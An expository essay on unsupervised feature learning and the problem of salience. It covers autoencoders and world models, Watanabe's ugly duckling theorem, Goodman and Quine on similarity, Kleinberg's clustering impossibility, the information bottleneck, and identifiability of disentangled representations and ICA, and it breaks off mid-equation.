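# Unsupervised feature learning and the problem of salience

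## Learning features without labels, and three meanings of "salient"

Unsupervised feature learning aims to have a machine form its own categories from raw, unlabelled data, such as photographs, sound or text. Its central difficulty is that data contain far more regularities than anyone cares about. Street photographs, for example, have regularities in the cars and pedestrians, but also in the shadows, the brickwork and the height of the camera. A learner of limited size can keep only some of these, and the problem of salience is how to determine which.

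A feature is a property of the input that a system computes and can use, such as whether a picture contains a face. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, treat a feature as a function f, where f(I) is its value for the input I. A neural network's activations are the numbers its units compute as it processes an input. A feature can be the activation of a single unit or a weighted sum of the activations of many units, which is called a direction. The representation of an input is the full set of feature values the system computes for it.

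Training adjusts a network to minimise or maximise a quantity called the objective, which is also called the loss when it is minimised. Usually many different solutions fit the training data equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one of them. The classic example is a preference for simple rules over complicated ones.

To find out whether a trained network contains a given feature, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the network, record its activations on labeled inputs (face or no face), and fit a linear classifier to those activations. If the classifier also does well on new inputs, the network holds the information in an easily usable form. Failure is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't recover. Probes are also limited to features that researchers have already thought of.

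In supervised learning, people supply the target output for each example. A photograph might be labelled "cat", and the objective penalises wrong answers. Unsupervised learning uses no such labels. An old example is sorting customers into groups by the similarity of their purchases. In self-supervised learning, which Lao (2026), in *Position*, counts as a branch of unsupervised learning, the target comes from the data themselves. For example, a program hides a word in a sentence, and the network has to predict it from the words around it.

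The simplest way to learn features without labels is to train an autoencoder, which consists of two networks in sequence. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list alone. The list is called the bottleneck because it is much smaller than the image, so the encoder cannot copy everything through. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, for instance the sum over all pixels of (x − x̂)², where x is the image and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Nobody specifies what the list should contain, so the encoder learns to keep whatever reduces the error.

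### The case for doing without labels

*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) names the cost of human annotation as the obstacle to training on hundreds of billions of images. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a family of image models trained without labels, presents self-supervised learning as a way to end the dependence on manual annotation.

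Labels also narrow what a model learns. *Transcending the Annotation Bottleneck* (2026), on biology and medicine, criticises supervised methods for typically discarding the vast majority of the information in the data and keeping what bears on the label. Training a network to distinguish tumours from healthy tissue doesn't reward it for keeping anything else in the scan, including signs of a disease nobody thought to ask about. A model trained without labels might keep those signs.

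Infants seem to learn categories before they have words for them. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned the brains of awake two-month-olds (101 in the final sample) while they looked at pictures of cats, trees, shopping carts and nine other kinds of thing. In a region that adults use for recognition, pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than pictures from different categories, even after the researchers allowed for size, elongation, colour and compactness. The pattern also resembled the one inside an artificial network that had learned from images without labels. Results from machines are encouraging too. In 2012, Google researchers found units that responded to faces and cats in a network trained on unlabelled video frames.

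The infant result is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears, because O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether two months of looking produced the categories or some biological mechanism sets them up from birth. If the categories are set up from birth, evolution has already done part of the selecting, and infants do not draw them from data alone. A machine's unlabelled data has also been partly selected. Lao points out that when an object sits in the middle of a photograph, a photographer chose to frame it there and the maker of a dataset chose to include the picture.

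Doersch and colleagues shared the aim but noted that "without labels, it is not even clear what should be represented." They asked how anyone could write an objective that favours objects when none of the objects has a label. Their solution was to take two patches from a photograph and train a network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. They expected this to be hard without recognising objects and their parts. The solution is clever, but it depends on their having known beforehand that they wanted the network to represent objects.

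### Bricks and road tiles

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, faced the same question while building agents that play video games. Each agent has an encoder that compresses the current frame, a memory network that predicts the next compressed frame, and a small controller that chooses the action. To train the first two parts, they recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in each game. The encoder was part of a variational autoencoder, which is the kind described above with noise added to the bottleneck. It reduced a frame of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, to 32 numbers in a racing game and 64 in a level of the shooting game Doom. They trained a separate encoder of the same design for each game, without giving either one any information about reward.

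In Doom, the autoencoder reproduced the detailed brick pattern on the side walls but did not reliably reproduce the number of monsters, whose fireballs the player has to dodge. In the racing game, it failed to reproduce tiles on the road, although the player earns points for visiting them.

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to unsupervised learning, since the encoder is trained without any information about what the task will require. The formula for reconstruction error may explain why the encoder captured the bricks in particular. The error is a sum over pixels, and a wall covers a great many of them, so reproducing its pattern reduces the error more than reproducing a small tile does, however many points the tile is worth. Pixel error can differ greatly from what a person would notice for the same reason. Ha and Schmidhuber did not measure how much the wall and the tile each contributed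 to the error, so this is only a plausible reading.

It is also a remark from their discussion section, not an experimental result, and the agent still performed well despite the loss of the tiles. The full system averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. The damage was greater in harder settings. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) describes tests in which natural video plays behind a simulated body that an agent must learn to move. The video dominated the reconstruction loss of Dreamer, a later agent that also learns by rebuilding its input, and Dreamer made no significant progress on the tasks. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) gives the loss of small but useful details as the reason for trying a less compressed kind of model on Atari games.

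Ha and Schmidhuber propose training the encoder together with a memory network that also predicts reward. The encoder may then concentrate on the parts of the image that matter for the task, but it may no longer be reusable for a new task without retraining. They did not try this, but others have since tried versions of it, and the results favour reward less clearly than one might expect. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports a test on 55 games with the second version of Dreamer, which learns from images and reward together. Blocking the image signal from shaping the representation made the agent worse on 51 games. Blocking the reward signal made it worse on 22 and better on 15, perhaps because features that are not tied to past rewards carry over better to new situations. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, likewise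 found that the third version's performance depends mostly on reconstruction.

Reward alone can be enough to train a useful model. MuZero predicts reward, value and moves without reconstructing images. It reached superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, according to a later survey also titled *World Models* (2026). But its model is specific to the task whose rewards trained it, a limitation that Ha and Schmidhuber foresaw.

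A compromise is to reconstruct only part of the image. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) train a mask to keep only the regions that reveal the agent's last action, and reconstruct only those. With distracting backgrounds, their agent averaged 490 points and DreamerV3 averaged 397. On the ordinary versions of the tasks, their agent averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777, so filtering seems to hurt performance when there is little to filter out. They also concede that the regions that reveal the agent's actions may not be the ones that matter for long-term reward.

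### Three senses of salience

"Salient" has at least three meanings. One could call the bricks salient because they took up so much of the image, or the road tiles because the driver needed them.

A regularity is prominent in the data if it accounts for much of the variation there. A feature is prominent in the model if a trained model represents it strongly and simply, so that a search of the model's activations finds it early. A feature is relevant if it matters for some stated purpose. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) calls relevance a property of the task and not of the world, and illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to fetch a key. With noise in the irrelevant half of its predictions, the agent took a path indistinguishable from that of an agent with a perfect model, but noise in the relevant half kept it from ever reaching the key. The division could fall elsewhere for a different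 task, such as designing new walls for Doom, where the bricks would be relevant.

Two other uses of the word are easy to confuse with these. In psychology, visual saliency is what makes something catch the eye, like a red berry among green leaves, and it depends on the viewer's visual system. Something can catch the eye without being relevant. For example, the mask that Islam and Huber trained on a running cheetah figure settled on the legs and suppressed the torso. In machine learning, a saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of one input influenced a particular output of a network. A feature can be prominent throughout a model and still not appear on the map, because that output did not depend on it.

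The three senses often go together, which is why people run them together, but each pair can come apart.

A regularity that is faint in the data can become prominent in the model. When Doersch and colleagues trained their network on the patch puzzle, it matched some patches to others from the same place in the frame, regardless of what they showed. This happened because some camera lenses focus colours slightly differently, which shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre and leaves fringes of green and magenta. The network could use these fringes to tell where on the lens a patch came from, which made the puzzle trivial. Removing the relevant colours barely changed how the patches looked. As a check, the researchers trained a network to predict the position of a patch directly. It was not very accurate overall, but on the best tenth of images its error was 0.255, against 0.371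 for always guessing the centre. With the colours removed, the error rose to 0.321.

A regularity can be prominent in the data but irrelevant. The bricks are one example, and Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, built another in which everything is measurable. Her images contain four variables that a task requires and a distractor that varies much more. A linear readout of the image recovers the four variables with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, but the distractor dominated reconstruction. Adding a reward did not fix this, because the reward was a single number that mixed the four variables together, and the trained model's code yielded an R² of only 0.10 for the full set. When the model had to predict all four separately, the R² was 0.765. A training signal can therefore reflect a purpose but contain too little information for the model to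 learn everything that purpose requires.

Finally, two features can be equally relevant to a task but account for very different amounts of the variation in a model's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network on strings of 32 binary digits to report the value of one particular digit and whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both features perfectly, and each determined exactly one output. But in the layer just before the output, the single digit, which was the easier feature, accounted for far more of the variation than the harder one. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature, as if the network computed nothing else. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Representation biases* (2025) concludes that people inspecting a network whose task they did not design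 may find some important parts of its behaviour hard to detect in its activations unless they already know which features to look for.

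## Why grouping things requires weighting their properties

Reconstruction error in effect weights things by how many pixels they cover. Satosi Watanabe, an early theorist of pattern recognition, argued in 1969 that a machine cannot avoid weights by grouping things simply because they are alike. Unless some properties count for more than others, any two things are exactly as alike as any other two.

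Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out Watanabe's argument in premises. With a last step added to bring in grouping, it goes like this:

1. Take every predicate that one could form about some things, such as "is white" or "is white or has a short neck". The number of predicates that two different things both satisfy is the same for every pair.
2. Every predicate corresponds to a property, so every pair also shares the same number of properties.
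3. How alike two things are depends only on how many properties they share and how many they do not.
4. So any two different things are exactly as alike as any other two.
5. A natural grouping puts together things that are more like each other than like the rest. So no grouping is natural.

Blumson calls the fourth step "barely believable", because it implies that a raven is as similar to a writing desk as to a magpie. We must therefore reject at least one premise. It can't be the first, at least for a finite collection, because Watanabe proved that one.

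### The ugly duckling theorem

Watanabe named his theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because the theorem implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. The proof is easiest with classes instead of predicates. The members of any class share the property of belonging to it.

With n objects there are 2^n possible classes, since each object can be either in or out of a class. For any two different objects a and b, 2^(n−2) classes contain both, because each of the other n − 2 objects can still be in or out. Likewise, 2^(n−2) classes contain neither, 2^(n−2) contain a but not b, and 2^(n−2) contain b but not a. These counts don't depend on which two objects a and b are, so every pair shares the same number of classes.

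With two swans, S and T, and a duckling, D, there are eight classes:

| Class | S and T | S and D | T and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | both out | both out | both out |
| {S} | split | split | both out |
| {T} | split | both out | split |
| {D} | both out | split | split |
| {S, T} | both in | split | split |
| {S, D} | split | both in | split |
| {T, D} | split | split | both in |
| {S, T, D} | both in | both in | both in |

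Each column has two "both in" entries, two "both out" and four "split". The class {S, T} contains only the two swans, but each swan also shares a class with only the duckling.

One natural measure of resemblance is the number of properties two things share divided by the number that at least one of them has. By the counts above, this ratio is 2^(n−2) / (3 × 2^(n−2)), or one third, for every pair.

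The theorem applies directly to digital images, because only finitely many are possible at a given size. Two frames of Doom that differ in a single pixel share exactly a quarter of all the classes of possible frames, and the same is true of a frame of Doom and a frame of static.

Counting only a few basic properties, and ignoring everything built out of them, does not solve the problem, because the choice of basic properties can decide which things count as similar. For example, one bird might be white with a long neck, a second white with a short neck, and a third dark with a short neck. Judged on "white" and "long-necked", the dark bird is more like the second bird, because they both have short necks, while it shares neither color nor neck length with the first. If we replace "long-necked" with "matched", which is true of a bird that is either both white and long-necked or neither, the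 two properties together still carry the same information. But the dark bird is now more like the first, since both are matched, and it agrees with the second on nothing.

Engineers face the same difficulty. According to the pattern-recognition website 37steps, someone who doubts the features they were given can add combinations of them, but the set soon becomes so large that a classifier overfits. So people mostly keep the original features, which leaves them "biased towards the given feature set".

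### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) used the same count in a broader attack on the idea of similarity. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they have to share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, because every pair has the same number. The remaining option is to count only the important properties, but Goodman called importance "a highly volatile matter". At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going, so each would sort the same bags differently.

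Goodman thought similarity was worse off than motion, which is also relative, because once we name the respect in which two things are similar, we no longer need the word "similar". If we say two bags are similar in being red, we mean only that both are red. His example of letters shows why this matters for a machine that sorts by appearance. A handwritten "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A". Someone who can read still groups "a" with "A", and the best account Goodman could find of what those two marks have in common was that both are a's.

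Nelson Goodman's best-known example, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns prediction. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Someone who expects the next emeralds to be like the earlier ones can therefore expect those first examined after t to be green or blue, depending on whether they expect them to share the property of being green or of being grue.

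Whether a colour word's definition has to mention a time depends on which words the language treats as basic. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a time t, but in a language where the basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, the definition of "green" has to mention t. Similarly, "long-necked" can be defined from "white" and "matched". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem.

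In "Natural Kinds" (1970), W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that animals do learn, so they cannot start out treating all properties alike. In an example quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some "prior spacing of qualities", Quine wrote, the animal could never form a habit, because "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different". This is the ugly duckling conclusion, and Quine uses it to show that any successful learner must already weight some properties more than others.

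He thought natural selection had supplied them. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says the sense of similarity is presumably a product of selection insofar as it fits the regularities of nature and makes simple predictions succeed. It also changes as a person grows up, and science eventually replaces it with standards drawn from theory.

This is a good explanation of how a child could sort the world sensibly without being told how. But the child still needs property weights, which come from the successes and failures of its ancestors. A newly built network has no such ancestors, so its designers have to supply its first property weights, whether or not they realize they are doing so.

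### From distances to groups

Even when the weights are settled and every pair of things has a definite distance, those distances don't by themselves determine the groups. Goodman imagined three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three, so knowing which pairs are alike doesn't settle whether the three belong together.

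Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved a more general result. A clustering function takes a set of points and the distances between them, and returns a partition, which is a division of the points into groups that do not overlap. It seems reasonable to ask for three things:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged. Switching from miles to kilometres shouldn't matter.
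- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances that make the function return it.
- Consistency: if points in the same group move closer together or stay put, and points in different groups move further apart or stay put, the partition remains the same.

Kleinberg proved that no function satisfies all three for any set of two or more points. Suppose a function did. By richness, some set of distances, d, makes the function put every point in its own group. Every pair of points is then in different groups, so by consistency any of the distances can grow without changing the result. Now take any other set of distances, e, and multiply them all by a number large enough that each is at least as big as the corresponding distance in d. By consistency, the function puts every point in its own group for the enlarged distances, and by scale invariance it does the same for e. The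 function therefore always returns this one grouping, which contradicts richness.

Informally, scale invariance rules out any absolute standard of "close", so the function can't distinguish a set of points that has spread out from one that has only been magnified.

A clustering method can satisfy any two of the conditions if it drops the third. Single linkage, for example, starts with each point alone and repeatedly joins the two nearest groups. It violates richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, and scale invariance if it stops when the nearest groups are more than a fixed distance apart. A person usually chooses that number or distance.

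The theorem is less damaging than its name suggests, because consistency is a strong requirement. If the points in one group draw together into two tight knots, it would be sensible to split the group, but consistency requires keeping it whole. Single linkage can meet all the conditions if consistency is suitably weakened. Some popular methods that normally break the original conditions also satisfy them when the data fall into well-separated clumps. The theorem still shows that a table of distances does not fully determine how to group the data.

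### Objections to the argument

Watanabe's equal treatment of all logical combinations is easy to challenge. "White" seems to be a real property in a way that "white or not square" is not. Some philosophers reject the second premise because they hold that properties are sparse, meaning that only some predicates correspond to a property.

Blumson shows that this is harder than it sounds. If we discard only the predicates that nothing satisfies, no object loses a property, so every pair still scores one third. At the other extreme, if we keep only complete descriptions, two different things share nothing, so every pair scores zero.

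The philosopher David Armstrong proposed something in between. If two real properties belong to the same thing, then having both is also a real property, but having one or the other is not. So if "white" and "long-necked" are real properties of a swan, "white and long-necked" is too. But being white is logically the same as being "white, or white and long-necked", which joins two real properties with "or". Armstrong's rule forbids this unless the two are the same property, so "white" must be the same property as "white and long-necked". The same reasoning applies to "long-necked", so all three are the same property. Each thing therefore has only one property, and any two different things again score zero.

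Some short lists of properties avoid this problem, and Blumson does not claim otherwise. A list of colours, shapes and sizes would give different scores to different pairs. But choosing which properties to list amounts to giving the listed ones a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Anyone who makes this objection therefore accepts that properties must have unequal weights, and only restricts the weights to two values.

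Blumson prefers graded weights and tries to constrain them using logic alone. He holds that a property like "red and round" should weigh at least as much as "red", and "red" at least as much as "red or green". The simplest rule with this result implies that if red and yellow had equal weights, and so did orange and purple, then "red or orange" would weigh the same as "yellow or purple". That seems wrong, because red and orange things resemble each other in colour and yellow and purple things do not. He therefore loosens the rule, which allows "red or orange" to weigh more but does not require it. The looser rule also leaves open whether the weights are facts about nature, as the philosopher David Lewis thought, or depend on people's interests, as Goodman thought.

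Simplicity is a more promising source of weights. A learner could favour classes with short descriptions. The choice of description language matters less as the data grow, because the shortest descriptions of a thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of symbols, however complicated the thing is. But that number can be very large, and for any limited amount of data a suitably odd language can make "grue" shorter than "green". Someone still has to choose the language, or build a network whose structure makes some functions easier to learn than others. Simplicity is also no guide to relevance. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the easy and hard features were equally relevant.

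The most serious objection is that properties cluster in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes natural kinds as groupings that do not depend on humans, and the chemical elements are the usual example. Boyd (1991) also counted kinds defined by clusters of properties as natural kinds. Birds tend to have feathers, beaks and wings, and something in their biology keeps these properties together. A learner that detected such clusters would have a reason to prefer "bird" to "bird or teapot", because knowing that something is a bird allows many more predictions about it.

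I don't think the ugly duckling theorem answers this, because it counts possible classes regardless of how often properties occur together.

However, the clusters depend on which properties we use to describe things. Suppose half of all birds are white and half are dark, and that nine in ten white birds have long necks while nine in ten dark birds have short ones. If we describe the birds by colour and neck length, they fall into two main groups. We can also call a bird "matched" if it is white and long-necked or dark and short-necked. If we describe the birds by colour and whether they are matched, the two properties are unrelated, because nine in ten birds of either colour are matched. The regularity now appears as the high proportion of matched birds instead of as two clusters.

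A defender of natural kinds can reply that the ordinary description is better because biological mechanisms act on necks and feathers, not on "matchedness". This is plausible, and would be better supported if learners of different designs converged on the same groupings. But it relies on knowledge of causes as well as observations, and a related impossibility theorem limits how far unlabelled data can reveal the hidden factors that produced it.

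Even if the world is full of natural kinds, a learner of limited size has to choose among them. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, allows that facts about nature may make a class relevant, but reads Goodman as claiming only that kinds are relevant for particular purposes. Biologists can classify organisms by form and function or by evolutionary history, and both classifications have a basis in nature. Boyd himself grants that for socially defined categories, where nature's "joints" lie depends partly on how people classify. Natural kinds may therefore give a learner grounds to ignore "grue" and "bird or teapot", but they don't determine whether it should use its capacity for bricks or for monsters.

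### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave this dependence on purpose a mathematical form. Claude Shannon had deliberately left relevance out of information theory, which he designed to deal with transmitting messages, not their value to the recipient. The standard theory of lossy compression does require a distortion function, such as an autoencoder's squared pixel error, to measure how bad it is to replace a signal x with a shorter code x̃. But the distortion function determines which features survive, so Tishby et al. call an arbitrary choice of it "an arbitrary feature selection".

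Their alternative is to name a second variable, Y, that the code should help to predict. For a recording of speech, X, it might be the transcript or the identity of the speaker. The method then looks for the rule p(x̃|x), the probability of giving signal x the code x̃, that minimises

L = I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y).

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. The first term penalizes detail kept about the recording, the second rewards information kept about Y, and β sets the weight of that reward. When β is zero, every recording gets the same code, and the code becomes more detailed as β grows. Tishby and colleagues state that no single trade-off is the right one, so β is a further choice.

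The best grouping depends on the choice of Y. Suppose Anna and Ben are each recorded saying "yes" and "no", giving four equally likely recordings, and let Y be the word. Grouping the recordings by word keeps one bit about the recording and one bit about Y, so L = 1 − β. Grouping them by speaker also keeps one bit about the recording but nothing about Y, so L = 1. Keeping all four separate gives L = 2 − β, and putting them all in one group gives L = 0. When β is greater than 1, grouping by word is best because it gives the lowest L. If Y is the speaker instead, grouping the same recordings by speaker is best.

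The general solution works in the same way:

p(x̃|x) = [p(x̃) / Z] exp(−β D),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y|x) log[p(y|x) / p(y|x̃)], summed over the values of Y. It measures how far the predictions about Y from the code differ from those from the original signal. Two signals tend to get the same code when they support the same predictions about Y, however different they are otherwise. Nobody has to choose a distortion function, because D takes its place, but D cannot be calculated until someone has named Y.

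Leaving Y out removes the second term, so the best code puts everything in one group rather than producing a neutral grouping. Using the recording itself as Y does not help either. The formula then becomes (1 − β) I(X̃; X), which is minimized by keeping nothing if β is below 1 and everything if β is above 1.

Tishby and colleagues also assume that the joint distribution of X and Y is known. Estimating it for speech recognition requires recordings paired with transcripts, which are labels. A learner without labels has to take its Y from the data, as Doersch and colleagues did with their patch puzzle. The choice of what to predict then determines which properties of X are relevant, as a label would have.

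## Whether unlabelled data can reveal the factors behind them

A learner might not have to choose what matters if it could work out what produced its data. The look of a street photograph depends on things such as the position of the sun, the cars on the road and the height of the camera. These are latent factors, unobserved variables that we assume generated the data. A representation that kept each factor separate would follow divisions in the world, so the designer would not have to supply them.

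Researchers call such a representation disentangled. They have no agreed formal definition, but they usually mean that a change in one factor should change only one number in the representation. In a disentangled representation of faces, moving the lamp might change only the third number, whereas in an entangled one it would change many.

Whether a learner can find these factors without labels depends on identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. In one of their examples, a program draws a number from a normal distribution and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore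 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and nobody could tell them apart from any number of flips. In practice, researchers usually accept identifiability up to trivial changes, such as listing the factors in a different order.

### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose every picture in a collection shows a square, and two factors determine how it looks: its brightness, z₁, and its size, z₂. They are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables:

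a = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

This rotates the plane by 45 degrees. Small bright squares have a high a, and large bright squares have a high b. Both a and b are normal, because sums and differences of independent normal variables are normal. Both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So a and b are also independent standard normals.

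Brightness and size could have generated the pictures, but so could two other factors, a and b, if the program first computed brightness as z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and size as z₂ = (b − a)/√2 and then drew the same square. Both accounts give every possible picture the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But a representation that is disentangled on the first account is entangled on the second, because changing a alone alters both brightness and size.

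The joint density of z₁ and z₂, exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/2π, depends only on the distance from the centre, so the data form a round cloud in which no direction stands out. Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, where they call it factor rotation.

### The impossibility theorem

The problem also affects distributions that are less symmetrical than the normal distribution. If brightness and size were uniform, the cloud would be a square, and a 45-degree rotation would be detectable because it would turn the square into a diamond. However, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem returns if the transformation can bend the space as well as rotate it.

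Let z consist of two or more independent factors with a probability density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The proof constructs f by turning the factors into normal variables, rotating them and turning them back:

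1. Replace each factor by its percentile, P(Zᵢ ≤ zᵢ). The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the number at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The results are independent standard normals, whatever the original distributions were.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard normals, but each one now mixes all the earlier ones.
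4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which gives each variable back its original distribution.

Only the third step mixes the variables, and infinitely many matrices will serve.

For example, two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 might have values 0.50 and 0.84. Converting them to standard normal values gives about 0 and 1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives −0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives 0.24 and 0.76. If only the first factor rises to 0.84, the normal values become 1 and 1, the rotation gives 0 and 1.41, and the final values are 0.50 and 0.92, so changing one original factor has changed both new ones.

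As with the squares, anyone who prefers f(z) to z can attach a program that undoes f before drawing the picture. Locatello and colleagues stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that this remains true with infinite data. With labelled data, by contrast, even a simple classifier that copies the labels of the nearest examples can approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows.

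The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Like the ugly duckling theorem, it applies to a learner with no preferences among the available descriptions. Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovering the factors requires both an inductive bias and data for which that bias favours the true solution.

### Twelve thousand models

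By 2019 researchers had proposed several methods for learning disentangled representations without labels. Most were variational autoencoders with an additional penalty. The β-VAE, for example, penalises information passing through the bottleneck more heavily than a standard variational autoencoder does. Others penalise statistical dependence between the numbers in the code.

Locatello and colleagues tested six of these methods on seven data sets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and models of cars. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. Because the true factors were known, they could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

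The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, on average, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, so a run with a bad setting often beat a run with a good one. Sparse autoencoders, a later tool for inspecting networks, are also sensitive to the seed.

All six measures of disentanglement require knowledge of the true factors, so they cannot identify the good runs when the data are unlabelled. Quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried using labels on one data set to choose a method and penalty strength for another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials, compared with about half for guessing. When they changed the measure as well as the data set, the figure fell to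 54.9%. It was 80.7% when both stayed the same, but that requires labels for the data in question.

The experiment used one network architecture and a range of penalty strengths fixed in advance, so other choices might have done better. The images were also much simpler than ordinary photographs. The same team reached similar conclusions from more than 14,000 models and eight data sets in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), and found that measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

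A few labels make a large difference. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that imprecise labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets. For 100,000 images, that is 10 to 500 labelled examples. Labelling that many takes little work, but the labels still reflect someone's decision about which factors to separate.

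### Independent component analysis

Without labels, a learner needs another assumption to rule out the rotated descriptions. The oldest successful assumption is that the factors combine linearly and are not normally distributed.

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain it with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, s₁ and s₂, with weights that depend on the distances:

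x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂ and x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂.

The task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) can do this if the voices are statistically independent and at most one of them is normally distributed.

For example, if both sources are uniform, their possible values fill a square. Mixing them with x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂ turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point in the directions (2, 2) and (3, 1). These are the weights of the two sources, so someone could work out the mixture from the edges. Normally distributed data has no such edges. For other non-normal distributions, ICA relies on the fact that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves, so it looks for the combinations of the recordings that are furthest from normal.

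Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that non-normality is enough, which is simplest with two sources. Rescaling the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance leaves only an unknown rotation. Suppose that rotating the true sources by an angle θ gave another independent pair, y₁ and y₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the logarithms of the sources' densities, the log density of the new pair is

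q₁(y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ) + q₂(−y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ).

Independence means that this splits into a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so differentiating it once by each variable must give zero:

cos θ sin θ [q₁″(s₁) − q₂″(s₂)] = 0.

If cos θ sin θ is zero, the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise q₁″ and q₂″ must be equal for every combination of s₁ and s₂, so both must be the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both sources are normal. Therefore, if either source is not normal, the only independent pair is the original one, apart from order, sign and scale.

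This is consistent with the impossibility theorem. The theorem's function f is nonlinear when the factors are not normal, and ICA rules out such a function by assuming that the sources add up.

### Time, side information and pairs

Photographs do not satisfy the assumption that factors mix linearly, because an object in front of another hides it instead of adding to it. If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is too weak a requirement to identify the factors. Georges Darmois showed this in 1952 with a construction that works for any two measurements, such as height and weight. It replaces each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, which makes the percentile independent of height. But one could also keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight, or start from some other combination of the two. All of these produce independent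 pairs, so independence gives no reason to prefer one.

Changes over time can provide a reason to prefer brightness and size to the rotated factors a and b. Suppose the squares come from a two-hour video. Brightness and size both have a variance of 1 in the first hour, as before, but the variance of brightness rises to 4 in the second. The covariance of a and b is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, and the rotated description that fit the first hour perfectly no longer fits.

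Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a method. They divide a recording into segments, train a network to tell which segment each moment came from, and apply linear ICA to the network's last layer of features. A perfectly trained network computes how much more probable a data point x is in segment τ than in the first segment. In their model this is

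log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + a constant for that segment,

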